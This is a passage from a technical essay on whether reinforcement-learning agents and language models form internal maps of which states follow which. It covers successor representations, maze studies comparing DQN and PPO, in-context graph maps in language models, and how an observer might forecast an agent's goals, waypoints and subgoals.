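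An error in the shape of an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−(1−γλ)t), where t is training time. With γ = 0.9 and t = 5, the constant list keeps 61 percent of its original size, the list that separates the two rooms keeps 24 percent, and the other four keep at most 0.3 percent. The table now mostly shows which room each state is in, even though there was no reward to learn about. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, prove a general version of this result. They also show that the structure depends on how the agent learns, and doesn't appear if the agent waits to see the total reward and learns from that, because all errors then shrink at the same rate.

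A neural network usually computes a state's value as V(s) = φ(s) · w, where φ(s) is a list of features and w is a set of weights. Lyle and Rowland consider a network that makes a very large number of value predictions from the same features, each with its own fixed, random weights. The features then change much like the errors in the table. If there is no reward and the eigenvalues of P are real and all differ in size, K features come to span the K leading eigenvectors as they shrink toward 0.

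If each prediction is about a different random reward, the features settle at Φ = MZ instead of vanishing. Z is a table of random numbers, so each feature is a random mixture of the SR's columns. If the random rewards are independent from state to state, the average squared distance between two states' features is proportional to the squared distance between their rows of M. In the six-state building, the rows for C and D are much further apart than the rows for A and C, so the features would reveal the doorway. The network would have learned an SR-like map without an explicit objective for temporal proximity.

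### Where the guarantee stops

An agent that learns from a single reward has no such guarantee. If reward is rare, the agent can predict nearly correct values by making its weights almost 0. Each change to the features is proportional to the weights, so the features then almost stop changing. Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, mention another shortcut, in which one feature equals the value. The predictions are then perfect, but the feature contains little other information about how states follow one another.

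Tang and Munos also allow the weights to change. They assume that the weights reach their best values before each change to the features, that the transitions are symmetric, and that the table of rewards R satisfies RRᵀ = I, which is approximately true when there are many independent random rewards. Under these conditions, training steadily moves the features toward the leading eigenvectors. With only one reward, training may not do this, even if the transitions are symmetric.

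Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an agent that predicts visits to every state, sampling all states equally. If the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the transition matrix P are real, the features can settle on any set of eigenvectors, but only the leading set is stable. If some eigenvalues are complex, the features may never settle. In a cycle of three states, for example, two features rotate forever. An agent that patrols a fixed circuit would have the same problem.

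Tang and Munos examined how much these assumptions matter by simulating 100 random environments with 30 states each, most without symmetric transitions. Features trained on eight random rewards captured the leading eigenvectors better than features trained on one, but progress was not always steady.

Lyle and Rowland let the weights change in a simulation of four rooms, with 10 features and 20 value predictions. One feature at first resembled a smooth eigenvector, as the theory predicts for fixed weights, but later settled on the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. In the six-state building, the corresponding eigenvector has scores of 1 for A and B, −2.26 for C, 2.26 for D, and −1 for E and F. Most pairs of linked states have scores of opposite sign, which is nearly the reverse of a map of temporal proximity.

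Larger agents depart from the theory in other ways. On 15 Atari games, Tang and Munos found that adding random value predictions improved a standard agent only marginally. Training the weights faster than the features, as their theory assumes, usually made the agent worse. All three analyses also assume a fixed policy and treat the features as a table, in which changing one state's features doesn't affect the others. But a learning agent's policy keeps changing, and one update to a neural network changes the features of many states. We can't tell from the theory whether a particular agent has a map, only how one could arise.

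### Two algorithms in one maze

Halvagal and colleagues studied agents learning in a simulated version of a labyrinth that other researchers had built for mice. Reaching the goal takes six left-or-right choices. The agents saw an overhead image of the maze and received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere.

Halvagal and colleagues trained two networks with identical layers up to the output. One used DQN (deep Q-network), which learns the value of each action and takes the best one. The other used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and learns state values to help it do so. Both learned to solve the maze. The researchers then recorded the networks' activity for every state and compared the patterns using cosine similarity.

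They grouped the states in two ways. In the first, two states are equivalent if some symmetry of the task turns one into the other, possibly with the actions relabeled. For example, in a square of four cells with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right, the other two corners are equivalent, because moving right from the top left is like moving up from the bottom right. In the second, two states are in the same group if they share a best action.

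In the DQN network, states that were equivalent by symmetry had similar patterns, while sharing a best action made little difference. The reverse was true in the PPO network, even though PPO also learned state values using the same layers. This was presumably because the training signal for actions was stronger.

The overlap between the two groupings was too small to explain the result for PPO. Of all pairs of states, 2.4 percent were equivalent by symmetry, 30 percent shared a best action, and about 1.5 percent met both conditions.

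DQN and PPO also differ in the data they use, since DQN learns from a store of old experience and PPO learns only from its recent behavior. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third algorithm, SARSA, which learns values, as DQN does, but from recent behavior, as PPO does. They used a smaller maze with four choices and retrained DQN and PPO on it. SARSA grouped states by symmetry, as DQN did, which suggests that learning values, rather than the source of the data, produces the grouping. One weakness is that SARSA needed extra rewards based on distance to the goal. Symmetric states are equally far from the goal, so these rewards may have encouraged the grouping.

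The results were less clear in other tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in the video game Pong, only DQN's patterns were more similar for mirror-image states than for random pairs of states, and in Pong the difference was slight. In CartPole, both networks also grouped states by action.

Halvagal and colleagues then tested whether the difference affects later learning by training agents on one of three Atari games and then on another. Earlier training raised DQN's final score in five of the six combinations, though one of those gains was almost zero. It raised PPO's final score in only one. These results fit the idea that symmetries carry over between games, but they do not establish the cause, because each combination had only three runs and the researchers did not try to change the representations.

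### The same maze described to a language model

The study also included a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The researchers described a maze of 15 junctions in six text formats, numbered the junctions at random, and asked the model to find a path to the goal from each starting point. They recorded its activity just after it had processed the starting point.

In every format, starting points with the same best first move had similar patterns. Starting points equivalent by symmetry had more similar patterns than others at the same depth in the maze only when the text made the structure easy to see. This effect was clearest when the maze was drawn in text characters, weaker when its connections were listed in order, and absent when the same connections were listed in random order. What a representation reveals about a task can therefore depend on how the task is presented, even when the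 information is the same. The similarity between starting points with the same best first move is less surprising, since the model was about to produce that move as text.

### Why neither grouping is temporal proximity

Two dead ends on opposite sides of a maze can be equivalent by symmetry even though the walk between them is one of the longest in the maze. In a grid, moving one cell always changes the distance to the goal by one step. Equivalent states are the same distance from the goal, so neighbors are never equivalent. The pairs that the DQN grouped by symmetry therefore included no neighbors.

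The DQN probably groups equivalent states because they have equal values in a maze with one goal. Halvagal and colleagues give the same explanation. This fits the theory, under which learning many value predictions should produce a map of transitions, but learning only one need not. A representation organized by value could help an observer estimate how soon the agent will reach the goal, but not which branch of the maze it is in.

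Sharing a best action also differs from temporal proximity. The best move may be a step to the right in two cells at opposite ends of the maze, but differ between neighboring cells on either side of a corner. Knowing that the agent's best move is "right" helps predict its next step but is little help in predicting its fiftieth.

However, the study does not show that these networks lack a map of temporal proximity. Halvagal and colleagues did not compare similarity with the number of steps between states or with an SR. Neighboring states might have had similar patterns in both networks without affecting the reported averages much. They used only one measure of similarity and did not test agents trained to learn an SR or a model of their environment. They also did not change the representations to see whether the agents' behavior changed too.

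Researchers have decoded plans from agents trained by reinforcement learning on the puzzle game Sokoban, so training on reward alone can produce internal information about the future. However, a plan is not a map of temporal proximity. To look for such a map in the labyrinth, researchers could check whether the representations of two states become less similar as the number of steps between the states grows, using only pairs that match equally well in value and best action. They could then train DQN again to predict several random rewards as well as the real one. If the theory applies to real networks, similarity should then depend more strongly on the number of steps.

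## What the tests have found in sequence and language models

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. This objective depends entirely on which tokens follow which, and includes no measure of distance. Researchers have found maps in models' activity as they process a prompt and in the weights they learn in training. These maps have been easier to find than to explain, and a model that has one doesn't always use it.

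### Why predicting the next token could produce a map

Suppose a model reads the random walker's route through the six-state building as a text, with one letter per state. To predict the next letter, the model compares its activity at the current letter with a vector for each possible next one. It therefore needs similar activity for states with similar successors, such as A and B, which can both lead to C.

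Neighbors do not always share a successor, however. C leads to A, B or D, and D leads to C, E or F, so C and D are linked but have no successor in common. A and D are two steps apart and do share one. If the cells of a square grid are colored like a chessboard, every step changes color, so adjacent cells never share a successor. Predicting one step ahead is therefore a reason to group cells that are two steps apart, but not to group neighbors.

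Many models avoid this problem by using the same vector for a token when they read it and when they predict it. In the simplest model of this kind, the score for v after u is Φ(u) · Φ(v), where Φ(u) is the vector for u. Linked states now need a large inner product, which pulls neighbors together. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, explain how longer distances can enter as well. Training amounts roughly to factorizing the table of links W, which means finding vectors whose inner products reproduce it. W is a sum over its eigenvectors eₖ, each weighted by its eigenvalue λₖ:

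W = Σₖ λₖ eₖeₖᵀ

The number of ℓ-step routes between two states is the corresponding entry of W^ℓ. This matrix has the same eigenvectors as W, with each eigenvalue λₖ raised to the power ℓ, so the large eigenvalues matter more as routes get longer. A model that keeps mainly the leading eigenvectors of W therefore keeps much of what determines the number of long routes.

The effect appears in the six-state building, where W has a 0 for both A–D and A–E because neither pair is linked, and a 1 for both A–B and C–D. Rebuilding W from its two leading eigenvectors gives 0.18 for A–D, which are two steps apart, and −0.04 for A–E, which are three steps apart. It also gives 0.64 for A–B but only 0.42 for C–D. Neither of these distinctions is present in any single training example.

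Most earlier theories attribute this compression to pressure on the model, such as having too few dimensions to store everything. Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the usual pressures by training two-layer models on single links with no penalty on large weights and with vectors of 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes. The vectors still settled on a few leading eigenvectors. Their partial explanation is that the other eigenvectors fade from the vectors during training, while the updates gradually stop acting on the leading ones.

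Deeper models can also learn the most negative eigenvectors, which push linked states apart, an effect Noroozizadeh and colleagues call zigzagging. This is useful because the leading eigenvectors alone give every token a high score for following itself (0.64 for A after A), even though a walk without pauses never stays in place. A test that only checks whether neighbors have similar patterns would miss that the model has stored the graph in an organized way.

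### Maps that form while a model reads

Park and colleagues looked for maps that a model builds from the prompt alone. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They assigned unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", to the nodes of a 16-word grid, a 10-word ring or a 30-word honeycomb. The prompt for the grid was a random walk, and the prompt for the ring was a series of randomly chosen pairs of neighbors.

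As the text grew longer, the words' average activity rearranged to match the graph, most clearly in the deeper layers. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring. The top two principal components matched the slow eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian closely for the grid and the ring (cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95) and less closely for the honeycomb (about 0.75). Smaller Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

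Park and colleagues also measured the total probability that the model gave to valid next words. It rose slowly and then steeply. Dirichlet energy, which measures how much linked words differ, reached its lowest point shortly before the steep rise. The steep rise began later for larger grids.

Lepori and colleagues repeated the test with three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and with OLMo 2, and recorded how much text each model needed for its best map. The amount ranged from 100 to 850 words for a 16-word grid, and from 100 to 1,550 for a 25-word grid. The largest Gemma did best on the smaller grid after about 350 words, by which point a walk has crossed each link about seven times in each direction. More text didn't always help, as OLMo's map of a 16-word line formed quickly and later collapsed.

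### Could mixing explain the picture?

The blog post that started from random vectors showed that a grid appears if each word's activity absorbs some of its neighbors' activity. A language model can do this, because its attention layers copy information from earlier words to later ones. Park and colleagues' pictures cannot rule out this explanation, because they come from words in the walk itself. The ring prompts weaken the effect, because the words before each pair are random and largely cancel out. Some of the effect remains, because the second word of each pair still follows a neighbor.

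Park and colleagues did test a related idea, that the model predicts well only because it repeats successors it has already seen. They assumed that such a copier would succeed whenever the current word had appeared before. With n words and l random draws, the chance of this is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

With 25 words, the curve passes 95 percent after 74 draws. The model improved slowly and then steeply, which did not fit this curve or a similar one for a copier that needs to see each word twice. A copier that needs more examples might still fit the model's improvement. Either way, the test concerns the model's predictions, while mixing is meant to explain its activity.

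Their intervention is more informative. In 1,000 prompts, they changed the top two principal components of the activity at the last word to match those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbor of the other word 61 percent of the time on the ring and 57 percent on the grid, compared with 20 and 17 percent without the change. Changing three components raised the figures to 77 and 68 percent. The change should have made little difference if the layout played no part in prediction, so the model uses the layout, at least in part, to predict the next word. This is compatible with mixing, since a model could use a layout that mixing had produced.

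A better test would show the words in a new order once the map had formed. Lepori and colleagues came close with prompts that gave the walk and then pairs of words related by a rule, such as "two cells down". The model's activity for the words matched the graph less well in these pairs than in the walk. Mixing would explain this, because the words no longer follow their neighbors. But the match would also weaken if the model had stored a map and failed to retrieve it.

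The best evidence that models do more than copy word pairs comes from a test using a hidden grid. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of the grid's 16 nodes a category, such as animals or food, and four words from that category. They generated text by walking the grid and choosing one of the node's four words at random at each step. They left out certain word pairs whose nodes were linked, then tested Gemma-2-27B on those pairs. After about 2,000 tokens, the model still favored words from neighboring nodes, though less strongly than for pairs it had seen.

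A model could not do this by copying exact pairs, but it could by copying loosely. The words at each node were alike in meaning, so if food words had followed animal words, the model could predict a food word after a new animal word without inferring the nodes from the walk. Assigning four unrelated words to each node would be a harder test.

### Straighter trajectories

Hosseini and colleagues also examined the path of the model's activity from word to word. If xₖ is the activity at word k, they measured the angle between the step from xₖ to xₖ₊₁ and the step from xₖ₊₁ to xₖ₊₂, which is 0 for a straight path. Straight paths are appealing because one can estimate the next pattern by extending the line through the last two.

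On a grid of 36 words, short test walks produced paths in the middle layers that were 0.75 standard deviations straighter after about 1,000 tokens of context than after a few dozen. Average straightness rose with the scores for valid next words, with a correlation of 0.99, though this comes from only five context lengths.

A map of the grid would straighten the path even if the model had not learned to extrapolate. Unrelated patterns of equal size produce an average angle of about 120 degrees. If the activity were a perfect flat map of the grid, a random walker away from the edges would continue straight a quarter of the time, turn at a right angle half the time and double back a quarter of the time, for an average of 90 degrees. The walker's next turn would be no easier to predict, and extending the line would pick the right neighbor only one time in four.

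Straightening also depends on the task. When the prompt listed questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals, the activity straightened over the repeated formatting between question and answer, but not over the answers. With riddles, the activity over the answer became less straight as the prompt included more examples. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models use different strategies for different tasks. The researchers did not change the activity to test whether straightness affects prediction.

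### A map can be present and unused

Lepori and colleagues tested whether a model can use its in-context map for anything other than continuing the walk. In one experiment, they changed only where the walk appeared. When it was at the start of the model's own reply, the open models reliably continued it with a valid word. When it was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, the models often failed, even though their maps were just as good, if anything slightly better. Lengthening the walk to 1,500 words did not help.

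In a harder task, the prompt contained a walk followed by several examples of a rule, such as pairs in which the second word lay two cells below the first. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models did best on the 16-word grid, with about 40 percent correct for rules of one or two steps. For a one-step rule, guessing a word that had appeared next to the given one would score 33 percent. When Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 percent. Those models could therefore apply the rule but had difficulty inferring the layout from the walk.

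This doesn't contradict the intervention by Park and colleagues. There, the layout influenced the next word of the walk, but the same kind of layout contributed little once the task changed. Anyone who claims that a model uses its map therefore has to say for which task.

Lepori and colleagues also tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models they checked were almost perfect when given the coordinates. All of these models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

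### Maps in the weights

A model can also learn a graph during training and store it in its weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues contrast two ways of doing this. In a lookup table, each node has an arbitrary vector, and a separate weight matrix records which nodes are linked:

score of v after u = Φ(u)ᵀ W′ Φ(v)

Here W′ serves as the table of links, and the vectors contain nothing about the graph. In geometric memory, by contrast, the vectors' positions reflect how many steps apart the nodes are, as in the factorized table above.

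To find out which kind models learn, they used path-star graphs, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one root. The largest graph had 10,000 paths. They trained the model on every link in the graph, one at a time, and on the complete paths to 75 percent of the endpoints. They then gave the model one of the remaining endpoints and tested whether it could produce the path from the root.

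Almost all the difficulty is in the first step. After that, each node has only one onward link, which the model has memorized. But the root has 10,000 links, and only the far end of the path indicates which is right. With a lookup table, the model would have to work back from the endpoint to the root, one node at a time, without writing anything down. Learning this from the final answer alone should be extremely hard, because a nearly correct chain of lookups scores no better than a wrong one. In theory, the effort grows exponentially with the length of the path.

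Transformers, the standard design for language models, and Mamba, a design without attention, both learned to choose the first step of the path to an unseen endpoint. On graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, their accuracy was as high as 100 percent, compared with 0.01 percent for guessing among 10,000 paths. They succeeded even when training on paths covered only the first step. When the graph was in the prompt rather than learned during training, and differed from one example to the next, transformers did no better than guessing, even on very small graphs.

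The vectors suggest how the model chooses the first step. The vector for a path's endpoint was more similar to the vector for the first node of that path than to those for the first nodes of other paths, so the model only has to find the neighbor of the root that best matches the endpoint. The pattern also appeared in training on single links alone, so practice at finding paths did not create it.

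Some evidence suggests that the models depend on this arrangement. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vectors to keep them from becoming organized, the models failed to learn the task. But freezing also leaves the model with less to adjust, so a stronger test is to move one endpoint's vector toward another path and check whether the model then chooses that path.

On the large graphs, the models had to be trained on each link in both directions, because a language model that has learned to produce B after A often can't produce A after B (the reversal curse), and this task starts at the far end. On small graphs, the geometry formed without the reversed links. Training in both directions is a drawback for forecasting, because the resulting map doesn't include the direction of travel.

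Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't explain why the models tend to learn a geometric map rather than a lookup table, and they acknowledge this in their paper's title. The models had enough capacity for a lookup table, and on small graphs one formed within two training steps, while a geometric map took about 100. A geometric map isn't much more compact either, since for sparse graphs like these a lookup table is at most twice as complex. The researchers suspect that transformers learn a mixture of the two, because the two-layer models, which can't store an ordinary lookup table, learned much tidier maps.

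### When the geometry fails to appear

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found that some graphs produce almost no geometry. They trained small transformers to name a valid successor for each of 60 nodes, and all the models learned to do this almost perfectly. They then measured the rank correlation, across pairs of nodes, between the number of steps separating the nodes on the graph and the distance between their patterns in the last layer.

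| Graph | Links trained in one direction | Links trained in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Cycle | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Random graph, three links per node | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Small-world graph (mostly local links, a few long ones) | not tested | 0.66 |

The column for both directions is the fairer comparison, because the distance between two patterns is the same in either direction. Using it hardly changes the order of the graphs. A simple linear model reached 0.55 on the small-world graph, so attention isn't responsible for the result.

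Reddy and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to symmetry. They argue that if many nodes are interchangeable, nothing forces the model to arrange them in any particular way. Their figures fit this explanation poorly. A one-way chain has no symmetry, since every node has its own place in the order, yet it scored 0.04. A ring in which each node links to the two nearest nodes on either side has 120 symmetries but scored 0.56.

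Shared successors, which they also mention, seem a better explanation. On that ring, adjacent nodes share two of their four successors, so learning to predict the next node already pulls their representations together. No two nodes share a successor on a one-way chain, and on a two-way cycle only nodes exactly two steps apart do, which is a small fraction of all pairs. If so, the correlation measures how well one-step predictions happen to track distance and doesn't show that the model has learned a map of the whole graph.

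The low scores are harder to reconcile with the results of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, who found geometry in small cycles and along the arms of their path-star graphs. The two groups used different models, graphs and measures. Zigzagging might explain part of the disagreement, because a cycle of 60 nodes can alternate perfectly, and a measure of plain distance would give that arrangement a low score. Reddy and colleagues accept that their measures could miss other kinds of organization. Running both sets of tests on the same trained models would show whether the two groups disagree about the models or only about what counts as geometry.

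### From word grids to a working agent

A language model agent repairing a program might pass through states such as "the test fails and the cause is unknown" and "the cause is known but the fix is untested". No single token stands for either state. The same state can look completely different in two programs, and the agent may pass through it only once in a job. By contrast, the maps in prompts formed after a model had read each word many times, and the maps in weights formed after training had covered every link.

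The agent also doesn't move at random, so even a complete map of which states can follow which would leave out most of what determines its route. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that their result concerns purely symbolic tasks and that tests of similar multi-step reasoning in ordinary language have had mixed results. Hosseini and colleagues found straighter trajectories in ordinary passages than in shuffled ones, but this doesn't show that the model has a map of states.

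The old problem of overlapping input would be severe in a test for temporal proximity in a coding agent, because almost all of the text in front of the model is the same at two successive moments. Its activity will therefore be similar at nearby moments, whatever it has learned about the task. A convincing test would have to define states by the condition of the program, such as which tests pass, and compare moments from separate jobs with little text in common. If activity were still less similar between states that are usually more steps apart, shared text could not explain the pattern.

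## From a map of states to a forecast: goals, waypoints and subgoals

Suppose an observer has used an agent's activity to recover the random walker's complete map of the six-state building, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent is at A. The map shows that B and C are near and E is far away, but an agent looking for food at B, E or F could use the same map. To forecast the next few moves, the observer also has to know what the agent wants and how it uses the map to choose an action.

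### Adding the goal

With a random-walk SR, the observer adds the goal by multiplying M by the rewards. If the only reward is one unit of food at E, each state's value is its entry for E: 0.79 for A and B, 0.97 for C, 1.64 for D, 1.91 for F and 2.60 for E itself. An agent that always steps to the neighbor with the highest value goes from A to C, then D, then E. If the food is at F instead, the forecast becomes C, D, F, and the map stays the same. An observer who knows only that the food is somewhere in the far room can still forecast the first two moves, because both routes go through the doorway.

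In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, Rangarajan and Rao (2026) built simulated agents that choose their moves in essentially this way. Each agent learns M by wandering at random, then steps toward the neighboring state with the highest value. When the goal moved from room to room in a four-room building, these agents headed for each new goal immediately, while an agent that had learned the values of actions directly needed a lot of retraining. Anyone who knew such an agent's map and current goal could work out its next move.

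The same study includes cases where a map and a destination are not enough to predict an agent's route. In a building with five rooms, one room on the shortest route gave the agent unreliable readings of its position. The agent weighed uncertainty against reward, and once the noise in those readings passed a certain level, it took a longer route through other rooms. An observer who didn't know about this preference would have predicted the shorter route. In another task, the agent had to fetch a key before it could collect the reward, so each location counted as two states, one with the key and one without. An observer who tracked only location would have confused the trip to the key with the trip from it.

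Following random-walk values uphill can also predict the wrong destination when there is more than one reward. Suppose there is one unit of food at B and 1.5 units at E, and the agent can stay and eat at every step. From C, going to B is worth 9 discounted units and going to E is worth 12.15, so an agent that plans well goes to E. But the random-walk values of C's neighbors are 3.78 for B, 3.43 for D and 3.09 for A, so following them uphill predicts B. These values are for an agent that keeps moving at random after its next move, so they give nearby food too much weight.

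Random-walk values also fade quickly with distance. In a long corridor with γ = 0.9, each step away from the food multiplies the value by about 0.63. At 25 steps, the value is less than a hundred-thousandth of its peak, and a tiny error in the map can reverse the slope. This may help explain why agents trained for 1,200 episodes with a single-level map in Rangarajan and Rao's experiments failed to reach goals 25 or more steps away.

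### Either one or both

An on-policy SR doesn't need a separate goal, because its entries already reflect the agent's usual destinations. For the agent that always walks to E, E has the largest entry in A's row. But when an agent's trips differ, the row averages over them, so very different habits can produce the same row.

Two agents start at S and end at Z, where they stay. The "either" agent goes to X or Y with equal chance, then to Z. Its SR entries for X and Y are each 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The "both" agent visits X and Y in random order on its first two steps with probability 0.526, and otherwise goes straight to Z. Its entry for X is 0.526 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81), which is also 0.45.

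| | "Either" agent | "Both" agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of visiting exactly one of X and Y | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of visiting both | 0 | 0.526 |
| Chance of visiting neither | 0 | 0.474 |
| SR entries for S, X, Y and Z | 1, 0.45, 0.45, 8.1 | 1, 0.45, 0.45, 8.1 |

The agents' rows for S are identical, so an observer who reads only that row can't tell them apart. But the right forecasts differ when the agent has just arrived at X, because the "either" agent will never go on to Y, while the "both" agent will do so half the time.

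If the probabilities of an agent's next state depend only on its current state, an observer with the whole table can recover them as P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ and simulate entire trips. This fails for the "both" agent, because its next move from X depends on whether it has already been to Y.

Adding maps with other horizons doesn't remove the problem. At γ = 0.5, the entry for X is 0.25 for the "either" agent and 0.20 for the "both" agent, but only because their visits differ in timing. Suppose one agent visits both states with probability 0.5 and otherwise neither, while another visits exactly one of them, on its first or second step at random. The two agents have the same chance of being at X at each step, so their entries for X are equal at every discount factor. Even a code with a separate probability for each future step could not distinguish them.

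*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of the SR that keeps a separate set of visits for each possible future, together with its probability. In the paper's example, an agent walks to the fork of a T-shaped maze, then goes right with probability 1/2, left with probability 1/3 or back with probability 1/6. An ordinary SR blends these three trips into one set of visits.

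With one unit of food at X and another at Y, the ordinary SR gives S a value of 0.9 for both agents above. The distributional version shows that the "either" agent always collects 0.9, while the "both" agent collects 1.71 with probability 0.526 and otherwise nothing. But a list of possible trips and their probabilities doesn't show which trip the agent is on. In the T-shaped maze, an observer with that list should predict "right" and would be correct half the time.

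### When the goal changes

An on-policy map also goes out of date when the agent's goal changes. If the food moves from E to F, an observer who relies on the old map will confidently predict E. Adding the new reward helps little, because the old map gives A, C and D a value of 0, so the values don't indicate a direction until the agent reaches D.

Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, try to make the map less sensitive to such changes. They use options, which last for several steps, as the units of the calculation:

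H(s, s′) = E[ Mₒ(s, s′) + γ^τ H(u, s′) ]

Here o is the option the agent chooses in s, and Mₒ(s, s′) is the discounted number of visits to s′ while that option lasts. The option takes τ steps and ends in state u, where the agent chooses again. The idea is that the best single moves may differ between goals, but larger units such as "go through the doorway" remain useful.

They trained agents in a four-room building to reach a goal 10 steps away, then moved the goal to a place 18 steps from the same start. All agents could choose from single moves and eight options. The ordinary SR changed drastically as agents learned the new route, while the hierarchical SR changed much less. Agents that used it as their state representation also adapted to the new goal in fewer episodes.

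This map is useful to the agent because it stays almost the same whichever goal the agent is pursuing, but that makes it less useful to an observer trying to tell which goal that is. The ordinary on-policy SR reveals a new destination only after the agent has changed its habits, and by then the observer could have seen the change by watching the agent.

### Waypoints between a start and a destination

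If the observer does know the destination, contrastive representations may help them infer the states along the way. Contrastive training teaches a network to recognize which states tend to follow which. In *Inference via Interpolation*, Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024) show that, under two assumptions, one can calculate the representation of a waypoint directly from the representations of the start and the destination.

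Let ψ(x) be the pattern for state x. During training, the program also learns a matrix Q that turns ψ(x) into a prediction of later patterns. This allows for direction, since climbing a mountain takes longer than sledding down it. One assumption is that the patterns across all the data follow a bell curve centered on zero, with the same variance c in every direction. The other is that training has reached its theoretical optimum, at which

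exp(−½‖Qψ(x) − ψ(y)‖²) is proportional to p(y | x) / p(y)

The right-hand side is the same ratio as in the earlier contrastive method, without the action. The pattern for a waypoint between a start s and a destination g then also follows a bell curve, with covariance Σ and

mean = Σ(Qψ(s) + Qᵀψ(g)), where Σ⁻¹ = (c/(c + 1))QᵀQ + ((c + 1)/c)I

The term Qψ(s) predicts forward from the start, and Qᵀψ(g) predicts backward from the destination. If Q is the identity matrix and c is very large, the mean is the midpoint between the two patterns. A series of waypoints is then evenly spaced along the straight line between them.

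In this case, Σ is I/2, compared with I for an observer who knows only the start, so knowing the destination halves the variance in every direction. If c is very small, all the patterns cluster near zero, and knowing both ends adds almost no information.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested these waypoints in a two-dimensional maze, using a simple controller that heads straight for its target. The controller reached 18 percent of the most difficult goals on its own and 84 percent when it followed the waypoints. Waypoints from principal components did not produce this improvement, nor did those from VIP, an existing method that trains representations to reflect temporal distance. A representation can evidently reflect how far apart two states are in time without placing the route between them on a straight line.

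The maze experiment shows that the waypoints are worth following, but the controller was made to follow them. Another experiment came closer to a forecast. The researchers took recordings of robotic door opening that they had kept out of training, with 39 measurements at each moment. They inferred a waypoint from the first and last moments of each recording and compared it with what actually happened. The errors were smaller than with principal components, VIP or interpolation between the raw measurements, and a hammering task gave similar results. However, the method used the end of each recording, which a forecaster would not have.

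The waypoints also have no exact times, because the theory draws them from discounted future visits. A bell curve has a single peak, so it poorly describes an agent that might pass an obstacle on either side. The predicted pattern could fall between the patterns for the two routes and match neither. How well the result holds when the assumptions are only roughly true is still an open question.

### Where the subgoals fall

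When the final destination is unknown, an observer may still be able to predict the next place where the agent will stop and choose again. Eigenoptions are one way to look for such places. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* defines them using an artificial reward. If e is an eigenvector of the SR, an agent that moves from s to s′ receives

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

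The option's policy collects as much of this reward as possible, and the option ends where the agent can't gain any more.

In the six-state building, the list of scores that separates the two rooms is 1 for A and B, 0.59 for C, −0.59 for D, and −1 for E and F. An agent at E receives a reward of 0.41 for stepping to D, 1.18 for crossing to C, and 0.41 for going on to A or B, where the option ends. Reversing the signs gives an option that ends at E or F. Most of the reward comes from crossing the doorway, but neither option ends there. In the four-room building, the corresponding options end in opposite corners.

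These corners are useful places to send an exploring agent, because random movement seldom reaches them, but they are poor guesses about where an agent with its own goal will stop. Doorways are safer guesses, since every route between rooms must pass through one. Kotamreddy and Machado (2025) compared options that end at such bottlenecks with eigenoptions in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*. To separate learning from exploration, they let the agents make only single moves during training and allowed options only in tests. Eigenoptions helped more at first, but agents using them could then stick with roundabout routes for longer.

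An observer who uses eigenoptions must also decide how many to use. There can be up to twice as many eigenoptions as states, and no rule determines the number. Kotamreddy and Machado tried several numbers and settled on 6 for four rooms and 24 for nine rooms. An observer who chose the number after seeing an agent's route could probably find some eigenoption to match it, so the observer has to choose the number before making the forecast.

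Knowing an agent's current option can be a better guide to what it will do next than knowing its goal. When Kotamreddy and Machado had agents discover options while learning a task, most runs went well, but in a few the agents struggled to find the goal. In one of these, the agent came close to the goal, then started another option that took it away. An observer who knew which option it had just started could have predicted this detour instead of assuming that the agent would take the last few steps to the goal.

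Rangarajan and Rao find subgoals by grouping states with similar rows in M into regions. The state where the agent crosses into another region becomes a subgoal. In a winding maze on a nine-by-nine grid, this method produced four regions, so the agent could plan a route to the goal as three moves between regions. It needed about a tenth as many training episodes as an agent that planned every step, because the map of regions became accurate long before the map of individual cells. Errors in the map should likewise affect a forecast of the next region less than a forecast of the next cell. But the researchers chose the number of regions by hand, and a different number would have produced different subgoals.

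### Subgoals in networks that predict other agents

These methods derive subgoals from an environment, but a particular agent may divide its behavior differently. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals inside networks that had learned to predict other agents' actions. They recorded expert agents visiting colored cells in a set order. In one version the agent moved on a seven-by-seven grid, and in the other it was a simulated four-legged robot whose actions set the forces on its eight joints. The networks learned to predict the next action and observation from these recordings, which had no goal labels.

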